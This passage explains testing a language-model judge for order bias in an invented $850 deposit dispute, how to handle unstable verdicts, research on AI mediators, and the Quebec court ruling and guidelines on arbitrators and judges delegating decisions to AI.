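The landlord's 17 and 9 wins fail the acceptance rule, so the tester can't report a reliable winner. The tester could call the result a tie, average the runs, ask for more evidence or pass the case to a person. Rerunning the judge until the result meets the rule isn't fair, because enough attempts could produce a pass by luck.

#### Calling it a tie

A tie doesn't settle who gets the $850. If the landlord has the burden of proof, a tie gives the tenant all of it. Splitting the money gives each party $425. Leaving the money where it is gives the landlord everything, because the landlord already holds the deposit.

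The burden of proof is a principled way to decide a dispute when the evidence fails to establish a fact, but an inconsistent judge is a different problem. If the tester ran each order once and let the landlord keep the money only if the landlord won both runs, then at the rates in the worked example the landlord would keep it 38% of the time, despite winning 65% of individual runs. Under this rule, the model's inconsistency would favor whichever party does not have the burden of proof.

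The finding "the evidence does not show" is different, because it is a judgment about the evidence. If the model had returned it in nearly every run in both orders, the burden of proof could properly settle the matter. In the worked example, the model returned it in only 10 of 40 runs.

#### Averaging the runs

Averaging works better for amounts. Suppose both parties accept that the tenant owes something for repainting, and the judge proposes $400 when it reads the landlord first and $300 when it reads the tenant first. If the right amount is between those figures, the average of $350 is off by at most $50.

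The stain appeared either before the tenancy or during it, so the landlord should receive either $0 or the full $850. Awarding 65%, or $552.50, would underpay the landlord by $297.50 if the stain appeared during the tenancy and overpay them by $552.50 if it appeared before.

Even if 65% were the true probability that the landlord was right, splitting the money 65/35 would produce a larger average error than giving the landlord everything. The expected error from the split would be 0.65 × $297.50 + 0.35 × $552.50, or about $387. Giving the landlord everything would have an expected error of 0.35 × $850, or about $298. The split rules out an $850 error but guarantees an error of at least $297.50. The parties may prefer that, but they should agree to it as a compromise, since it isn't a finding about the stain.

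#### Adding evidence or asking a person

Getting more evidence is the best response when more exists, because it can settle the question that made the judge's decisions unstable. The tester could ask both parties for dated photographs, messages from the first week of the tenancy, an earlier inspection report or the carpet supplier's records. Both parties should see and answer any new evidence. The tester then repeats all 40 runs under the same acceptance rule.

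If no more evidence is available, a person should decide. They should read the original submissions and form a provisional view before seeing any model verdict, since 26 wins for the landlord could look like stronger support than they are. They can also question the tenant about the checklist and assess the answer. The person may also be wrong, but they can explain the decision and take responsibility for it.

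### Proposing a settlement instead of deciding

A mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement and cannot impose one. A biased model is therefore less dangerous as a mediator, because either party can refuse its proposal. But a tenant who sees only "$800 back" cannot know that the same model would have proposed $1,000 if the submissions had been in the opposite order.

Research on AI mediators has examined other outcomes. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. Each dispute had a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. There was only marginal evidence that it also helped the parties find deals that were better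 for both.

Hale and Gratch measured joint gains by adding the buyer's and seller's scores, which were based on what each had said they wanted. That total can't show whether a deal favored one side, because a 60–60 deal and an 80–40 deal both add up to 120. Anyone testing for bias would need to look at each side's score separately.

A larger simulation also relied mainly on combined measures. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) generated more than 14,000 mediations from 330 Chinese civil disputes, with models playing the parties and mediators. They measured acceptance, average satisfaction, consensus and the risk of litigation. Average satisfaction can be the same when one party is delighted and the other miserable as when both are moderately satisfied.

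Chen and colleagues also asked legal experts to compare human and simulated mediators on 20 disputes. On awareness of fairness, the experts preferred the human in five disputes, the simulation in two and neither in 13. The difference between five and two could easily be due to chance. The experts were rating the mediators' conduct, and those ratings don't show whether the proposed sum would change with the order of the submissions.

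A more direct test is for the mediator to ask the model for a proposed sum many times in each order. Suppose, in another invented example, that 20 proposals with the tenant first average $1,000 and 20 with the landlord first average $800. If the proposals in each set have a standard deviation of $200, the order effect is $200 with a margin of error of about $124. The mediator could then show the parties the range from $800 to $1,000, or explain that $900 is the average of the two sets.

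This test would miss a model that favours landlords equally in both orders. Detecting that bias would require an outside standard, such as sums that experienced mediators proposed for the same disputes.

### What the law requires of the person deciding

In April 2026, a Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award because he had handed part of his job to AI. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first of its kind by any state court.

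A care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement came after the contract's 90-day deadline. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court found that all the cases and scholarship supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning were fictitious. The case numbers he cited led to unrelated decisions.

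Under Quebec law, a court can set aside an arbitration award if the agreed procedure was not followed, but not merely because the award is wrong or the arbitrator used AI. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten names, so they were entitled to his own decision and reasons. He could get help with research or translation but could not delegate the decision. The court inferred, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence, that he had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

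That inference is open to question. Fictitious citations strongly suggest that the arbitrator used a chatbot and show that nobody checked its output, but he might have reached his own conclusion first and used the chatbot to find support for it. The Quebec Superior Court answered that writing reasons is part of deciding, because a decision-maker who tries to justify a first impression often discovers that it was wrong.

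The award's outcome may have been correct. The court rejected a separate argument that the deadline was unlawful, noting that an appeal court had upheld a similar notice requirement. It still set the award aside because the false authorities were central to the reasoning and the parties could no longer trust the process. The court added that an award can stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

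The decision does not bind courts outside Quebec. But Kluwer Arbitration Blog points out that the Quebec rule closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, an international treaty on enforcing arbitration awards, and in a model law that many countries have adopted. Courts elsewhere may therefore find the reasoning useful.

#### Overreliance without false citations

Biased verdicts are harder to detect than citations to fictitious cases. Suppose an arbitrator in the deposit dispute runs the model once, with the landlord's submission first, and adopts its finding. The award cites only the real lease and checklist, so a reader can't tell from it that reversing the submissions might have changed the winner. Simson (2026) raises the same problem in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asking how anyone could identify excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as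 hallucinations.

A record of every run would help the parties find an order effect. It would also show that the arbitrator had asked a model to weigh the evidence, which may be improper unless the parties agreed to it.

Quebec's courts have jointly adopted stricter guidelines, after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision contained fake case law (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). Judges may use generative AI to correct or translate text they have written, or to find information in specified sources, but not to assess evidence, determine an outcome or draft reasons. A Quebec judge following these guidelines could not use the 40-run procedure to decide who stained the carpet, however carefully a tester designed it.

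India's Supreme Court has proposed a similar division of responsibility. Its draft regulations of June 2026 would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment" and hold only the human decision-maker accountable, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*. In July, the court condemned two tribunals for relying on hallucinated material as precedent.

Consent may matter in private arbitration. The Quebec judgment rests largely on what the parties had agreed, so parties who knowingly choose an AI-led process would have less reason to complain that a model took part. But the court also relied on public confidence and the ban on delegating decisions, and consent might not answer those concerns. A general agreement to "use AI" would be weak protection, so the parties should know which model will read their submissions, what it will decide, what checks it must pass and who can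 overrule it.

### Whether a model should decide at all

The best argument for using models is that many small disputes may otherwise get no hearing. Filing with the American Arbitration Association's AI service costs $2,500, more than the tenant's deposit, while 40 runs of a model can cost less than a dollar. The Quebec Superior Court quoted an earlier ruling that courts should welcome and regulate technology that improves access to justice rather than ban it.

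Order bias is also easier to test for in a model than in a human judge. But finding a bias doesn't remove it, and passing an order test can give false reassurance. If the landlord's polished writing influences the model enough, the landlord will win in both orders. A system that automatically accepts stable verdicts could therefore let through the cases where style has the most influence.

The Quebec Superior Court gives other reasons for caution. The more persuasive ones are hidden bias and public trust. A losing tenant can't tell from the model's reasons whether the checklist or the landlord's prose determined the result. The court's argument that computer programs are too rigid for discretionary decisions, because they follow programmed logic to a predetermined result, is outdated. A language model can have the opposite problem and pick different winners for the same case.

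How much the model should do depends on the task. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog cites a 2025 arbitration survey in which 77% of respondents were comfortable with AI help in calculating damages, costs and interest, and 66% supported using it to summarise submissions. That ranking makes sense because a calculation is easier to check than a summary, and a summary is easier to check than a judgment about who is telling the truth.

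In the deposit dispute, a model can list the facts the parties agree on, point out that the tenant hasn't answered the checklist, check the arithmetic and suggest settlement terms. The parties could also ask it for a non-binding opinion, provided they see the results from both orders. With 17 wins in one order and 9 in the other, its opinion on the carpet is too unstable to justify taking $850 from either party. If they can't settle and have no more evidence, a person should decide when the stain appeared or apply the burden of proof.
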